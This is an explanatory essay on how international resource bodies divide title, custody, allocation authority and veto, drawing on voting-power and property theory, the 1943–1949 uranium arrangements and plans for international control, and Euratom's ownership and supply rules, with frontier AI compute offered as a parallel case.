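# Title, custody, allocation and veto: four separate powers of international resource bodies

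## Four powers over a shared resource

International resource bodies are organisations that states create by treaty to manage a material that many of them need and few trust the others to handle alone. Since 1943 governments have created, or tried to create, such bodies for uranium, tin, coffee, oil and the minerals of the deep seabed. A founding treaty can give the body four different powers. *Title* is legal ownership of the resource, whoever holds or uses it. *Custody* is physical possession, or control of the place where the resource lies. *Allocation authority* is the right to decide who may use the resource, how much and for what, including the body's own use. A *veto* is the power to stop an act or a decision. These powers rarely come together, although people often speak of an agency "controlling" a resource as if they did.

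The same question now arises for frontier compute, the large clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. A cluster links many thousands of processors closely enough to work on a single calculation, in buildings with their own large supply of power and cooling. Unlike a drum of uranium, the chips can be used from another continent, so nothing has to move when the user changes. Computing capacity also cannot be stored, so any hour a chip stands idle is lost. But the chips are physical objects with a legal owner, and they sit on the territory of some state, the *host state*, so all four powers can apply to them.

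### One hundred tonnes of fuel

Suppose an international body owns 100 tonnes of reactor fuel, stored in a depot in a host state, and the body's staff control access to it. Another state, the applicant, wants all of it for its power stations. A rival state, the objector, does not want the applicant to have the fuel, but at the start it can only complain. The body approves the request and the applicant gets 100 tonnes.

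If title alone moves to the host state, the applicant still gets its 100 tonnes, because the body still decides where the fuel goes and its staff still open the gate. But the host state now collects the payment, bears the loss if the price falls before the sale, and risks having its own creditors seize the stock.

If the body regains title but the host state's army takes over the keys instead, an applicant can hold a valid allocation of the body's fuel and still depend on the host state to let any of it leave the depot. Lawyers call the ordinary version of this arrangement bailment. *Possession in the Common Law* (1964) describes possession as passing to the keeper, while the owner retains a right to immediate possession. That right is valuable against a warehouse company but less so against a government, because there may be no court that can compel a government to comply. The article also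 gives examples of judges who carefully distinguish "custody" from "possession" and then use one word for the other, so a treaty's wording is a weak guide to who has the keys. Even in the starting case, the body's custody depended partly on the host state's tolerance, since the state controlled the road outside.

In the next case, the body regains custody of the fuel, but a committee of large fuel-consuming states has the power to allocate it. The committee sends 70 tonnes to its own members and leaves 30 for the applicant. The body still owns and holds the fuel, but its only role in the decision is to ship the fuel and collect the payment.

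The final case restores the original arrangement but gives the objector a veto over the body's decisions. When the objector uses it, neither party gets any fuel, because the fuel stays in the depot. The veto is a poor way to obtain fuel, but the objector can use it to bargain for something else in return for lifting it. Of the four changes, only the transfer of title did not affect the applicant's tonnage.

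### Vetoes over states and vetoes over the body

The objector is a member with a veto over the body, but a body can also hold a veto over states. Suppose the applicant already owns 20 tonnes of fuel and may sell it to a neighbour only if the body agrees. The body can then block the sale of fuel that it neither owns nor stores.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) measured a member's powers to initiate and to prevent action separately from the organisation's power to act. Each veto that a member gains over the body increases that member's power to prevent action and reduces the body's power to act. By contrast, a veto that the body holds over states extends its power over them, provided it can still reach decisions.

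That proviso matters when a treaty contains both kinds of veto. Suppose the applicant needs the body's approval to sell its 20 tonnes, and any member can block an approval. A single objector can then stop the applicant from selling its own property, a power that perhaps nobody meant to grant. If instead the sale may go ahead unless the body forbids it, an ally of the applicant can block the prohibition, and the body's veto over states has no effect. The vetoes are the same in both cases, but the treaty has a different *default rule*, which settles what happens when the body reaches no decision.

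### Who wins a deadlock

For example, the body might have ten members and 100 votes, with 50 votes held by four producers and 50 by six consumers. The producers have 30, 10, 5 and 5 votes. The largest consumer has 25 and the other five have 5 each. All four producers and two small consumers support a motion to send the 100 tonnes to the applicant, which makes six members and 60 votes in favour. The largest consumer and the other three small ones vote against it.

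Under a *weighted majority*, members cast unequal numbers of votes, usually based on their trade or contributions. A *distributed majority* requires a majority in each of two or more groups, here producers and consumers. *Consensus* means a decision stands only if no member formally objects. It is a little looser than unanimity because a member can stay silent. The last column below applies Coleman's method, which considers every possible set of supporters once (1,024 sets for ten members) and counts those that can carry a motion.

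| Rule | Result of the vote | Smallest opposition that can stop a motion | Sets of supporters that can carry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, more than half | Passes, 6 to 4 | 5 members | 386 |
| Weighted, more than half | Passes, 60 to 40 | 50 votes | 456 |
| Weighted, two thirds | Deadlock, 7 votes short | 35 votes | 235 |
| Distributed, more than half of the votes in each group | Deadlock, consumers 10 to 40 | The largest consumer alone, with 25 votes | 248 |
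| Consensus | Deadlock | Any one member | 1 |

The distributed majority was meant to balance producers and consumers as groups, but it gives the largest state in each group a veto. The largest producer has 30 of the 50 producer votes and the largest consumer has exactly half of the consumer votes, so no motion can pass without the support of both.

The default rule determines the outcome in the three deadlocked cases. If an application fails unless the members approve it, the applicant gets nothing. If it passes unless they refuse it, the opponents have to carry a motion of refusal, and they can't, because 40 votes fall short of two thirds, no producer will join them, and there is no consensus for refusing. The applicant then gets all 100 tonnes, although nobody has changed their mind. Alternatively, last year's shares could roll over, or the question could pass to the chair. The chair would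 then have allocation authority whenever the members disagree, and the side the chair favours would have good reason to keep disagreeing.

Coleman's own example was the United Nations Security Council, which he found could barely act under its original design. The original rule required seven votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, his method shows that only 57 of the 2,048 possible sets of supporters, 2.8 per cent, could pass a decision. When the Council grew to fifteen members and required nine votes, the share fell to 2.6 per cent. These counts treat every set of supporters as equally likely, although in practice some alliances are always more likely than others.

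### Vetoes that matter and vetoes that don't

The political scientist George Tsebelis built his theory around that objection. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The effect of veto players depends on how many there are, how far apart their preferences lie, and how united each one is internally. Suppose one member with a veto will accept any allocation to the applicant up to 20 tonnes, and another will accept up to 80. The applicant can get at most 20 tonnes. Adding a veto holder that would accept up to 50 doesn't change that limit, and Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". Adding one that would accept at most 5 lowers the limit to 5 tonnes. The number of vetoes alone can therefore overstate or understate how much they constrain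 an agreement.

Whoever drafts a take-it-or-leave-it proposal also has power, since that player picks its favourite among the outcomes the others will accept. The drafter has many outcomes to choose from when the ceiling is 80 tonnes, but so few when it is 5 tonnes that it hardly matters who drafts the proposal.

Tsebelis offers European law-making as evidence. By his account, the governments of the European Community worked by unanimity in practice, which made each of them a veto player, until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments that gave up their vetoes also wanted a single market, so the new voting rule can't fully explain the result. Tsebelis adds that people who like the status quo will like a system that cannot change it. For resource bodies,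 however, the status quo isn't always obvious. In legislatures, he notes, the default is usually the existing law. But a stock of fuel runs down and supply contracts expire, so the drafters of a treaty have to choose a default that will favour some parties over others.

When many parties can each veto the use of a resource, it may go unused. Heller (1998) developed this idea from a puzzle about Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. In a commons, everybody may use a resource and nobody can keep the others out, so people overuse it. In what Heller calls an "anticommons", several holders can each exclude the rest and none can go ahead alone, so the resource is underused. If a delivery needs five consents and each is 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, it goes ahead about a third of the time; with ten consents,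 it goes ahead about one time in nine. Like-minded states don't decide independently, so their odds of agreeing are better than this. Underuse also isn't always a loss, since a body whose purpose is to keep fuel out of weapons may count a full depot as a success.

### Owning a thing and controlling it

The fuel example treated title as separable from the other powers, and legal theory supports this. The classic account is Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which Hodgson (2012) introduced to new readers in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*. Honoré divided ownership into separate incidents, among them the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage how others use it and take the income from it. An owner can give up several of these for years and still be the owner.

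*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) distinguishes five rights over fisheries and other shared resources. Access is the right to enter, and withdrawal is the right to take something out. Management is the right to regulate use, exclusion is the right to decide who may enter, and alienation is the right to sell or lease management and exclusion. The paper most emphasizes the difference between exercising a right and helping to write the rules that define it. Alaskan salmon fishers can sell their permits, but a state commission sets the number of permits, and the fishers have no direct part in making the rules. Cod fishers in Newfoundland can't sell their rights over the fishing ground, but a local committee runs the lottery for berths, which only local fishers may enter. The Newfoundland fishers therefore have more power than the Alaskans, even though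 they have less they can sell.

In these terms, allocation authority combines management with exclusion, and title comes closest to alienation. Custody has no good counterpart, since nobody has physical control of a shoal of cod. Schlager and Ostrom also found that people who can manage a resource and exclude others from it, but not sell their rights, often have enough reason to invest for the long term. That suggests a body can be a careful steward without title, although their cases are mostly local fisheries, whose communities differ from a board of rival governments.

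Economists have made the strongest case that ownership matters. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the press decides, a power Grossman and Hart call residual control. The two sides can still bargain over the extra run, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and so gets a larger share of the gain. Because both sides expect this, ownership affects how much each invests beforehand. By the same logic, a host state may hold back from building a better depot if the body controls every use of it that the agreement doesn't cover.

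Suppose the treaty covers fuel for power stations and the applicant wants some for a ship. On Grossman and Hart's reasoning, the owner decides. But they don't distinguish between ownership and control, and come close to defining ownership as control. Legal title under a treaty is narrower, and states tend to regard whatever they have not expressly given away as still theirs. So the theory is a reason to look for whoever decides when the text is silent, but not to assume that this will be the holder of title. A further caution is that the evidence comes from commerce. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs reviews empirical work on international production, which he calls suggestive, and sets out limitations of the approach.

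### Exclusivity and borrowing

*Exclusivity* is a ban on obtaining or using the resource except through the body. Without it, an applicant that the body turns down can buy elsewhere. If outside suppliers charge 10 per cent more, a refusal costs the applicant roughly 10 per cent of the price, and so does an objector's veto. With exclusivity, the applicant has no other supplier and its power stations stop. Exclusivity therefore makes the powers of allocation and veto much stronger, even if the text on allocation and voting stays the same. As owner, the body can also set its own price because it is the only seller. These effects last only while the ban holds, and a large supplier outside the treaty can undo it.

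The right to borrow lets a body hold title to more fuel than its members paid for. Say fuel costs $1 million a tonne and the members pay in $100 million, enough for 100 tonnes. Lenders will advance three quarters of the value of any fuel the body pledges to them. The body pledges its 100 tonnes and buys 75 more, then pledges those and buys another 56. If it continues, it ends up with nearly 400 tonnes and nearly $300 million of debt. It then has about four times the weight in the market, bought with money its members never voted. Governments that control a body's budget have an informal veto over what it does, and borrowing weakens that veto. With this much debt, a fall of one quarter in the fuel price would wipe out everything the members paid in. The lenders also gain a say in what the body does. Grossman and Hart mention a firm that cannot sell a machine without the permission of the lenders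 who hold it as collateral.

### Tests for abuse and paralysis

Dividing power reduces the risk of misuse but raises the risk of deadlock. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyze this trade-off in economic terms in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib) links what a collective activity costs a person to how the group makes decisions. Part of that cost is what others can impose by outvoting that person, which is lowest when everyone must agree, according to *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib). The rest is the effort of reaching agreement, which depends on the share of the group that must consent. The following chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), treats that effort as the only economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

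The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) concludes that under any rule weaker than unanimity, some people can impose costs on others who did not consent. Taken literally, this would make every lost vote an abuse, which is too broad to be useful. It is also too narrow, because unanimity protects members from the body's actions but not from its failures to act, and it does not protect outsiders.

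*Abuse* here therefore means using a power outside the purpose given in the founding text, or in a way that burdens people who had no say. A state that joined knowing the voting rule had a say even if it later lost a vote, unlike a state outside the treaty that must pay whatever price the body fixes.

*Paralysis* means that a power exists on paper but nobody can exercise it because a required consent is missing. Showing paralysis requires identifying the missing consent and an occasion when somebody tried to use the power or had a clear reason to. The term does not cover a dormant power, which no one has yet wanted to use, or a proposal that failed because most members disliked it.

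Paralysis and abuse of the veto can occur together. If the objector blocks the applicant's fuel until the applicant gives way in a quarrel over fishing grounds, it both paralyses the body and abuses its veto.

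## 1943 to 1949: joint uranium purchasing and the plan for world ownership

The earliest of these bodies came out of the secret *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved to speed up the building of an atomic bomb. Vetoes were a large part of the agreement. Each leader promised not to use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent, and not to pass on information about the project unless both agreed. Because the United States was carrying most of the cost, Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American President considered fair. Britain could therefore veto the most important use the Americans might make of their uranium, and the President had something close to a veto over any future British nuclear industry.

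To run the partnership, the two leaders set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It could allocate materials, apparatus and plant that were in short supply. The agreement contained no voting rule and the Committee was subject to the control of the governments, so the Americans could not use their three seats to outvote the other members. An allocation needed the consent of the members' governments.

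In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created a second body, the Combined Development Trust, to find and buy uranium and thorium outside the United States, Britain, the Dominions, India and Burma. Its six trustees took direction from the Committee. The main source was the Belgian Congo. In the State Department's text of the 1944 agreement with Belgium, the Trust is the agent of the American and British governments and contracts with a company acting for Union Minière, the producer. Belgium agreed to control all uranium and thorium ores in its territories, and in return could join on equitable terms in any commercial use of the ore for energy. The people of the Congo, then a Belgian colony, had no part in these negotiations. The Trust might hold ore for a while, but it bought for a joint account, and the Committee decided who received the ore.

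The Trust's chairman was Major General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes his goal as control of the world market in uranium ore. By the end of 1945 he seemed close to achieving it. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, estimated that the countries in the group controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output from countries then producing it.

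Groves's longer-term forecast was much less favourable to the group. Of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon work commercially, the British Empire had 60 per cent and Sweden 40. Of the poorer ores that might be mined in ten years or more if cost didn't matter, the group had 35 per cent, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves saw no possibility of controlling the whole world supply. He also assumed that 100 tons was a workable minimum stock for an atomic project. That assumption probably weakens the 97 per cent figure more than his forecasts do, because a government that needs only 100 tons can get it from a small share of the market.

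The arrangement ran smoothly during the war. At a meeting in the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, the Committee allocated all the Trust's uranium to the United States until the fighting ended. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) also record Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson giving British consent to the use of the bomb against Japan, a month before Hiroshima. The Committee took the veto seriously enough to record this consent, but Britain did not use it to bargain because the two governments wanted the same thing.

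### Half the ore, then nearly all of it

At that meeting the British members had pointed out that the wartime allocation would leave their country with no reserve. They raised the point again in April 1946, when Britain was planning large reactors. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* proposed dividing all the ore received since Japan's surrender equally between the United States on one side and Britain and Canada on the other, because each side had financed half of the Trust. This claim was based on ownership, whereas the Americans came to argue for allocation by need.

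In July 1946 the governments accepted an equal split of uranium between the United States and Britain as an interim measure. As a result, British stocks grew far beyond what the country could use while the American programme ran short, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy.

The Committee had already deadlocked on the exchange of information. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this covered the information Britain needed for its plutonium programme. Truman replied that it covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. The American members also worried that the United Nations Charter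 would oblige them to register any new agreement, which might damage the public talks on international control. In April 1946 the Committee passed the question back to the governments. This was paralysis in the strict sense, because the British members tried to use the Committee's powers and the American members did not consent.

American officials reopened the talks in late 1947 because they needed the ore. Many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) show that Robert Lovett, then Acting Secretary of State, argued against this. He thought no British government could surrender such an important security asset for a sum that would do little to relieve its financial crisis. South Africa, another possible supplier, was outside the aid programme, and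 Belgium already had a contract. Lovett preferred to appeal to common security. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that when he opened the talks in December, he proposed a fresh start rather than argue over the old texts.

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, reported the results to a congressional committee. The British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their stock of about 3,200 tons. But they conceded the Congo's entire output for two years, along with 250 tons already on the way to Britain, and agreed to run down their stock to a working minimum. Lovett had told two senators earlier that month that this meant cutting the stock to almost a fifth of its existing size, or roughly 640 tons, which implies that about 2,500 tons would eventually become available to the Americans.

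The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) describe the formula for transferring ore from Britain to the United States. If the American reserve fell below a year's minimum requirement, the British had to earmark an amount equal to the shortfall. If it fell below seven months' requirement, they had to ship the amount missing. If American plants needed at least 100 tons a month, for example, and had 1,000 tons in reserve, Britain would set aside 200 tons in its own stores. If the reserve were 600 tons, Britain would have to ship 100. Earmarked ore was therefore in British custody, but whether Britain could keep it depended on American stocks. Once the governments had agreed on the formula, they did not need to decide each transfer separately.

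The three governments recorded the deal on 7 January 1948 as a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement that Lovett's lawyers believed did not need the Senate's approval. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb, and released Britain from the clause on commercial benefits, so each side lost a veto over the other. Britain gained technical cooperation in nine agreed areas and kept its two seats on the Committee, which continued to allocate ore.

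Lovett told Congress that the Americans stood to learn more than they shared, and Arneson later wrote that Washington had shared less than London wanted. It is hard to say what Britain gained by giving up the veto alone, because the ore, the information and the old clauses were negotiated together. Custody of the ore probably gave Britain more leverage than the veto did. The Americans had to negotiate because thousands of tons were stored in Britain.

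The Committee had more control over how much ore was allocated than over what it was used for. In March 1948 British officials told the State Department that they had been working on atomic weapons since the beginning of 1947. The American members decided that this should not affect the existing arrangements. The allocations had been based on an estimate of British needs that covered the whole British programme, whatever the ore was for.

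### A world owner

While the United States and Britain were secretly buying uranium together, they were publicly discussing how to hand control of it to a world agency. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, wrote the American plan. The board's members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project. The board advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

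The consultants doubted that inspection could work by itself. If nations were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to establish what its owner intended. Under the plan, only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation regardless of intent. This exclusive right would help detect violations as well as give the Authority power. The consultants hoped it would make elaborate inspection unnecessary outside the control of raw materials.

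The Authority would own every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, or control it under an effective lease. It would mine the ore, run the refineries and own the stockpiles. It would also own and operate the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material, including the existing American works at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The Authority would therefore hold both title and custody wherever the consultants saw a danger.

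States could operate the safer installations with leased material. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and receive the fuel, which would remain the Authority's property. Private laboratories would deal with their own government. As owner, the Authority could set conditions on the fuel's use and send staff wherever it was used. The consultants expected these visits, which would combine technical advice with inspection, to reveal more than formal policing would. Power reactors would have to wait several years, until the Authority's plants had produced enough material.

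The leases relied on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make fuel useless for weapons but usable in reactors. Doubts appeared within weeks, and the State Department announced in a press notice about the plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that Groves had gathered leading scientists from the bomb project to consider how much safety the treatment offered. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study this period for lessons about technologies such as AI, state in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that denaturing is not technically possible. If they are right, the line between safe and dangerous material was unreliable, and states would have had custody of fuel that was easier to use in a bomb than the consultants supposed.

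The Authority's custody of the dangerous plants had a different weakness, since the host state's army would always be close enough to seize them. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain an advantage by seizing those on its territory, because the others could do the same. They did not claim that the Authority could stop a seizure. The later Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency contains a similar rule against concentrating stocks in one country, and some recent plans would spread AI data centres among states for the same reason.

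Such a balance deters a seizure only if the other hosts can respond about as quickly, and it may put plants in places that don't need the electricity. The consultants raised the second problem but didn't solve it. They also left the main allocation questions for whoever governed the Authority to answer: how to divide fuel among states, what to charge for it, and which mines to work when the world did not need them all.

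### Punishment and the order of disarmament

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would still manage dangerous plants and own their product, but its control over raw materials would be looser. It would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with a form of control that depended on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as transferring mining and refining to private industry, although the speech leaves the matter open.

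Baruch's main addition was a demand for penalties, fixed in advance, for five offences, which included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment of itself or a friend, but Baruch insisted that for atomic violations "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be too little time for a long debate, because he estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

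The plan would come into force in stages. The Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, and the United States would release information and hand over its facilities in later stages. The United States would stop making bombs only when the control system was operating and the penalties were in place. The order of these steps, rather than a voting rule, gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits near the beginning, while the Americans would give up little and could abandon the process partway through.

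Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. They would punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would continue to apply to all atomic matters. The Soviet Union later partly changed its position on inspection and timing, as the last column shows.

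| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to uranium and thorium | Authority, or an effective lease of the deposits | "Dominion", in a form that varies by deposit | States |
| Custody of dangerous plants | Authority | Authority | States, with international inspection in the later proposals |
| Allocation of fuel | Authority, by licence and lease | Authority, by licence and lease | Quotas for each country, as proposed in 1948 |
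| Veto over punishment | No special rule | None for atomic violations | Security Council veto remains |
| End of American bombs | In phases, after the Authority exists | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months (1946); together with controls (1948) |

### The majority plan

In December 1946 the Commission approved a plan based on Baruch's by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council in one passage, but the ten votes and two abstentions match the Commission, which had twelve members (the Council's eleven and Canada).

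The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) followed at the end of the month. It recommended against two vetoes that people often treat as one, a veto over the control agency's work and a veto over punishment. No government could block an inspection or otherwise stop the agency from carrying out its treaty duties, and the Council's unanimity rule would not affect its work. No state that wilfully broke the treaty could use a veto to escape the consequences it had agreed to. The agency would report serious violations to the Security Council, the General Assembly and the treaty's members. But the Commission never fully explained how the agency would relate to the Council, so it remained unclear who would act if the Council was deadlocked.

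Under the plan the majority developed in 1947 and 1948, the agency would own both the raw materials and the fissionable material made from them. A state with a reactor on its soil would use the agency's fuel under conditions the state could not change. The treaty would set the principles for producing and using atomic energy, and the agency would have to follow them. The agency's discretion would depend on how specific those principles were. A hostile majority can't legally reduce a quantity that a treaty fixes for each country, but it can decide what is fair if the treaty promises only a fair distribution. The governments never agreed on figures for national quotas, and the Soviet delegate complained in 1948 that the quota problem had received too little attention.

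### The Soviet objections

Andrei Vyshinsky, who put the Soviet case to the General Assembly in 1948, objected to international ownership on legal, economic and strategic grounds. His legal objection was that the plan denied the sovereignty of states. The Canadian and British delegates accepted that states would lose some sovereign rights, but answered that all international cooperation involves such a loss. Their answer is sound, but it does not settle how much sovereignty a government should surrender, or to whom.

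Vyshinsky warned that the agency could easily paralyse a country's economic development. Western delegates replied that Canada and the United States would be contributing the most, and that atomic energy would bring its full benefits only through international development. But contributing the most is less risky for a government that expects to be in the majority. Under exclusivity, a country that the agency refused would have no other lawful source of nuclear fuel. If the agency's board had the same twelve members as the Commission, and they divided as they had in the Commission's vote, the Soviet Union and Poland would lose a vote on such a refusal under a two-thirds rule even if two of the other ten left the majority. This arithmetic is the best support for Vyshinsky's charge that the agency would be an international trust under American domination.

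His strategic objection was that inspectors would learn where Soviet heavy industry and armaments works were, giving American commanders a map of targets. This fits awkwardly with the Soviet counter-offer of national ownership with inspection and quotas, because those inspectors would also learn a good deal about a country's plants unless their access was very narrow. The objection still has some force against the majority plan, since an agency that permanently surveyed deposits and ran plants would see much more. The objection also explains why the majority doubted that inspection under the Soviet proposal would find a hidden programme.

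India, like the Soviet Union, opposed international ownership. Its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the majority plan in substance but would not accept international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil and other materials remained privately owned. She thought full and free inspection, together with control of production, would be a sufficient safeguard. Because India had no bomb and was not defending a veto in the Security Council, its position is some of the best evidence that ownership was an obstacle in its own right.

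### Did the veto sink the plan?

There is evidence for the common account that the plan failed because the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. Gromyko insisted in his proposal on keeping the veto, and in 1948 Vyshinsky was still objecting that the agency would act against violators by majority vote, outside the Security Council.

Even if Baruch had left the Council's veto alone, the Soviet Union would have faced an agency that owned its uranium, ran plants on its territory and made decisions by a majority it could not lead. It would also have had to disclose its deposits while the United States kept its bombs. Nearly everything Vyshinsky objected to in 1948 would have remained in the plan. The veto mattered to Moscow largely because of these other terms. With only two reliable votes out of twelve, the Soviet Union needed some protection from the majority, which the veto already gave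 it.

The veto over punishment also mattered less than the argument about it suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been a threat of war, which the other powers could make without a Council resolution. A veto over the agency's daily work would have been much more useful to the Soviet Union, which could have used it to block an inspection or an unfavourable allocation before any question of punishment arose.

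The dispute over the order of disarmament also explains only part of the failure to agree. By 1948 the Soviet Union had dropped its demand that the ban come first and would accept a ban and a control system that took effect together. There was still no agreement, because the two sides disagreed about ownership and about what inspection could achieve.

The plan may also have failed whatever its terms. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure overdetermined. In their account, by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union was doing much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. They rely mainly on American history because there is less work on Soviet policy, so Moscow's real reasons are less certain than its public statements. If neither government would have signed anything, the proposed terms explain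 what they argued about better than why the plan failed. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming the veto alone, and suggests that ownership, voting strength and the order of disarmament were at least as important.

The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes throughout the negotiations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, even though less than four years earlier Groves had counted 97 per cent of current uranium output as controlled by the Trust's countries. The test ended the American monopoly, so the United States could no longer offer to give it up.

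## Euratom since 1957: common ownership without control of use

Eleven years after the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed world ownership of dangerous nuclear material, six European states adopted common ownership on a smaller scale. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (1957) in Rome on 25 March. Since then Euratom has owned nearly all the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries, but the companies that hold this material decide what to do with it.

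### The bargain of 1955 to 1957

In the negotiations, France wanted Euratom to own all fissile material and to have a monopoly over buying and supplying it. The French delegation argued that a monopoly would give every user equal access and make it easier to check what users did with the material. Without such checks, the Americans would either refuse to cooperate or impose their own controls. France also hoped that Euratom would carry as much weight in nuclear affairs as the United States or the Soviet Union.

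*Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, from the history archive CVCE, gives two other French aims as decisive: to prevent West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry, and to secure plenty of cheap material for France's more advanced plants. In December 1956 France asked its partners to guarantee it preferential supplies for ten years, which supports this reading because it is hard to reconcile with equal access.

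The partners objected, West Germany most of all, because it wanted to build up its own industry. France replied that ownership and the monopoly were non-negotiable, but it offered to let a state buy from outside the Community if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on terms different from those of the world market. France and West Germany went on arguing about ownership into the new year. On 19 and 20 February 1957, heads of government and foreign ministers meeting in Paris agreed that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium.

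Ore and natural uranium therefore stayed with their existing owners. But the supply monopoly still covered these materials, so West Germany narrowed the Community's title much more than the Community's power over contracts.

### What the treaty grants

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the text in force, keeps title and supply in separate chapters. Under Article 86, the Community owns special fissile material that a state, person or company produces or imports and that is subject to Euratom's safeguards, the inspections and accounts that detect diversion. Safeguards don't extend to material for defence, so the Community has no title to the plutonium in French weapons, even though the planners of 1946 most wanted to put weapons material in international hands.

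Article 87 gives the holder an "unlimited right of use and consumption", provided the holder acquired the material properly and respects the rules on safeguards, health and safety, and the Supply Agency's right of option. Under Article 89, the holder also takes any gain or loss in the material's value, so Euratom, unlike the bare owner in the example of the 100 tonnes of fuel, doesn't bear the loss when the price falls.

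Articles 52 to 62 create the Euratom Supply Agency and give it a right of option and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The right of option lets the Agency buy first, so producers in the member states must offer it their ores, source materials and special fissile materials before they use, move or store them. The exclusive right applies to material from inside and outside the Community. Because it covers source materials such as natural uranium, it extends to material that the Community will never own.

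Even with these powers, the Agency has little discretion under the treaty over who gets what. It must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. If supplies run short, it must normally share them in proportion to the orders. If three utilities order 60, 40 and 20 tonnes and only 90 tonnes are on offer, each receives three quarters of its order, or 45, 30 and 15 tonnes, however urgently one of them needs the fuel. The Agency also may not discriminate according to intended use, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by an outside supplier. It therefore has almost no power of its own to restrict what a European buyer does with the fuel, although a foreign seller can.

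The Agency answers to the Commission, the Community's executive, which issues directives to it, appoints its director general and can veto its decisions. Users and producers can refer the Agency's acts to the Commission, which has a month to decide.

Two of the exceptions that France offered in 1956 remain in Article 66. If the Commission finds that the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or only at excessively high prices, users may for one year contract directly with suppliers outside the Community. The Commission can still object to any contract that conflicts with the treaty's objectives.

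### From import to reactor

Suppose a Spanish utility wants to buy enriched uranium from an American company. Under the procedure that has largely replaced the Agency's formal collection of orders and offers, the utility chooses the supplier, negotiates the price and submits the contract to the Agency. The American company still has both title and custody at this stage, but the Agency can stop the purchase by refusing to sign.

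When the uranium enters the Community, Euratom takes title and the utility takes custody. The Agency credits the utility with €40 million for the imported material and debits it €40 million for the material left in its possession. The entries cancel out, so the Community acquires the uranium without paying for it. If the uranium's market value later falls to €30 million, the utility bears the €10 million loss.

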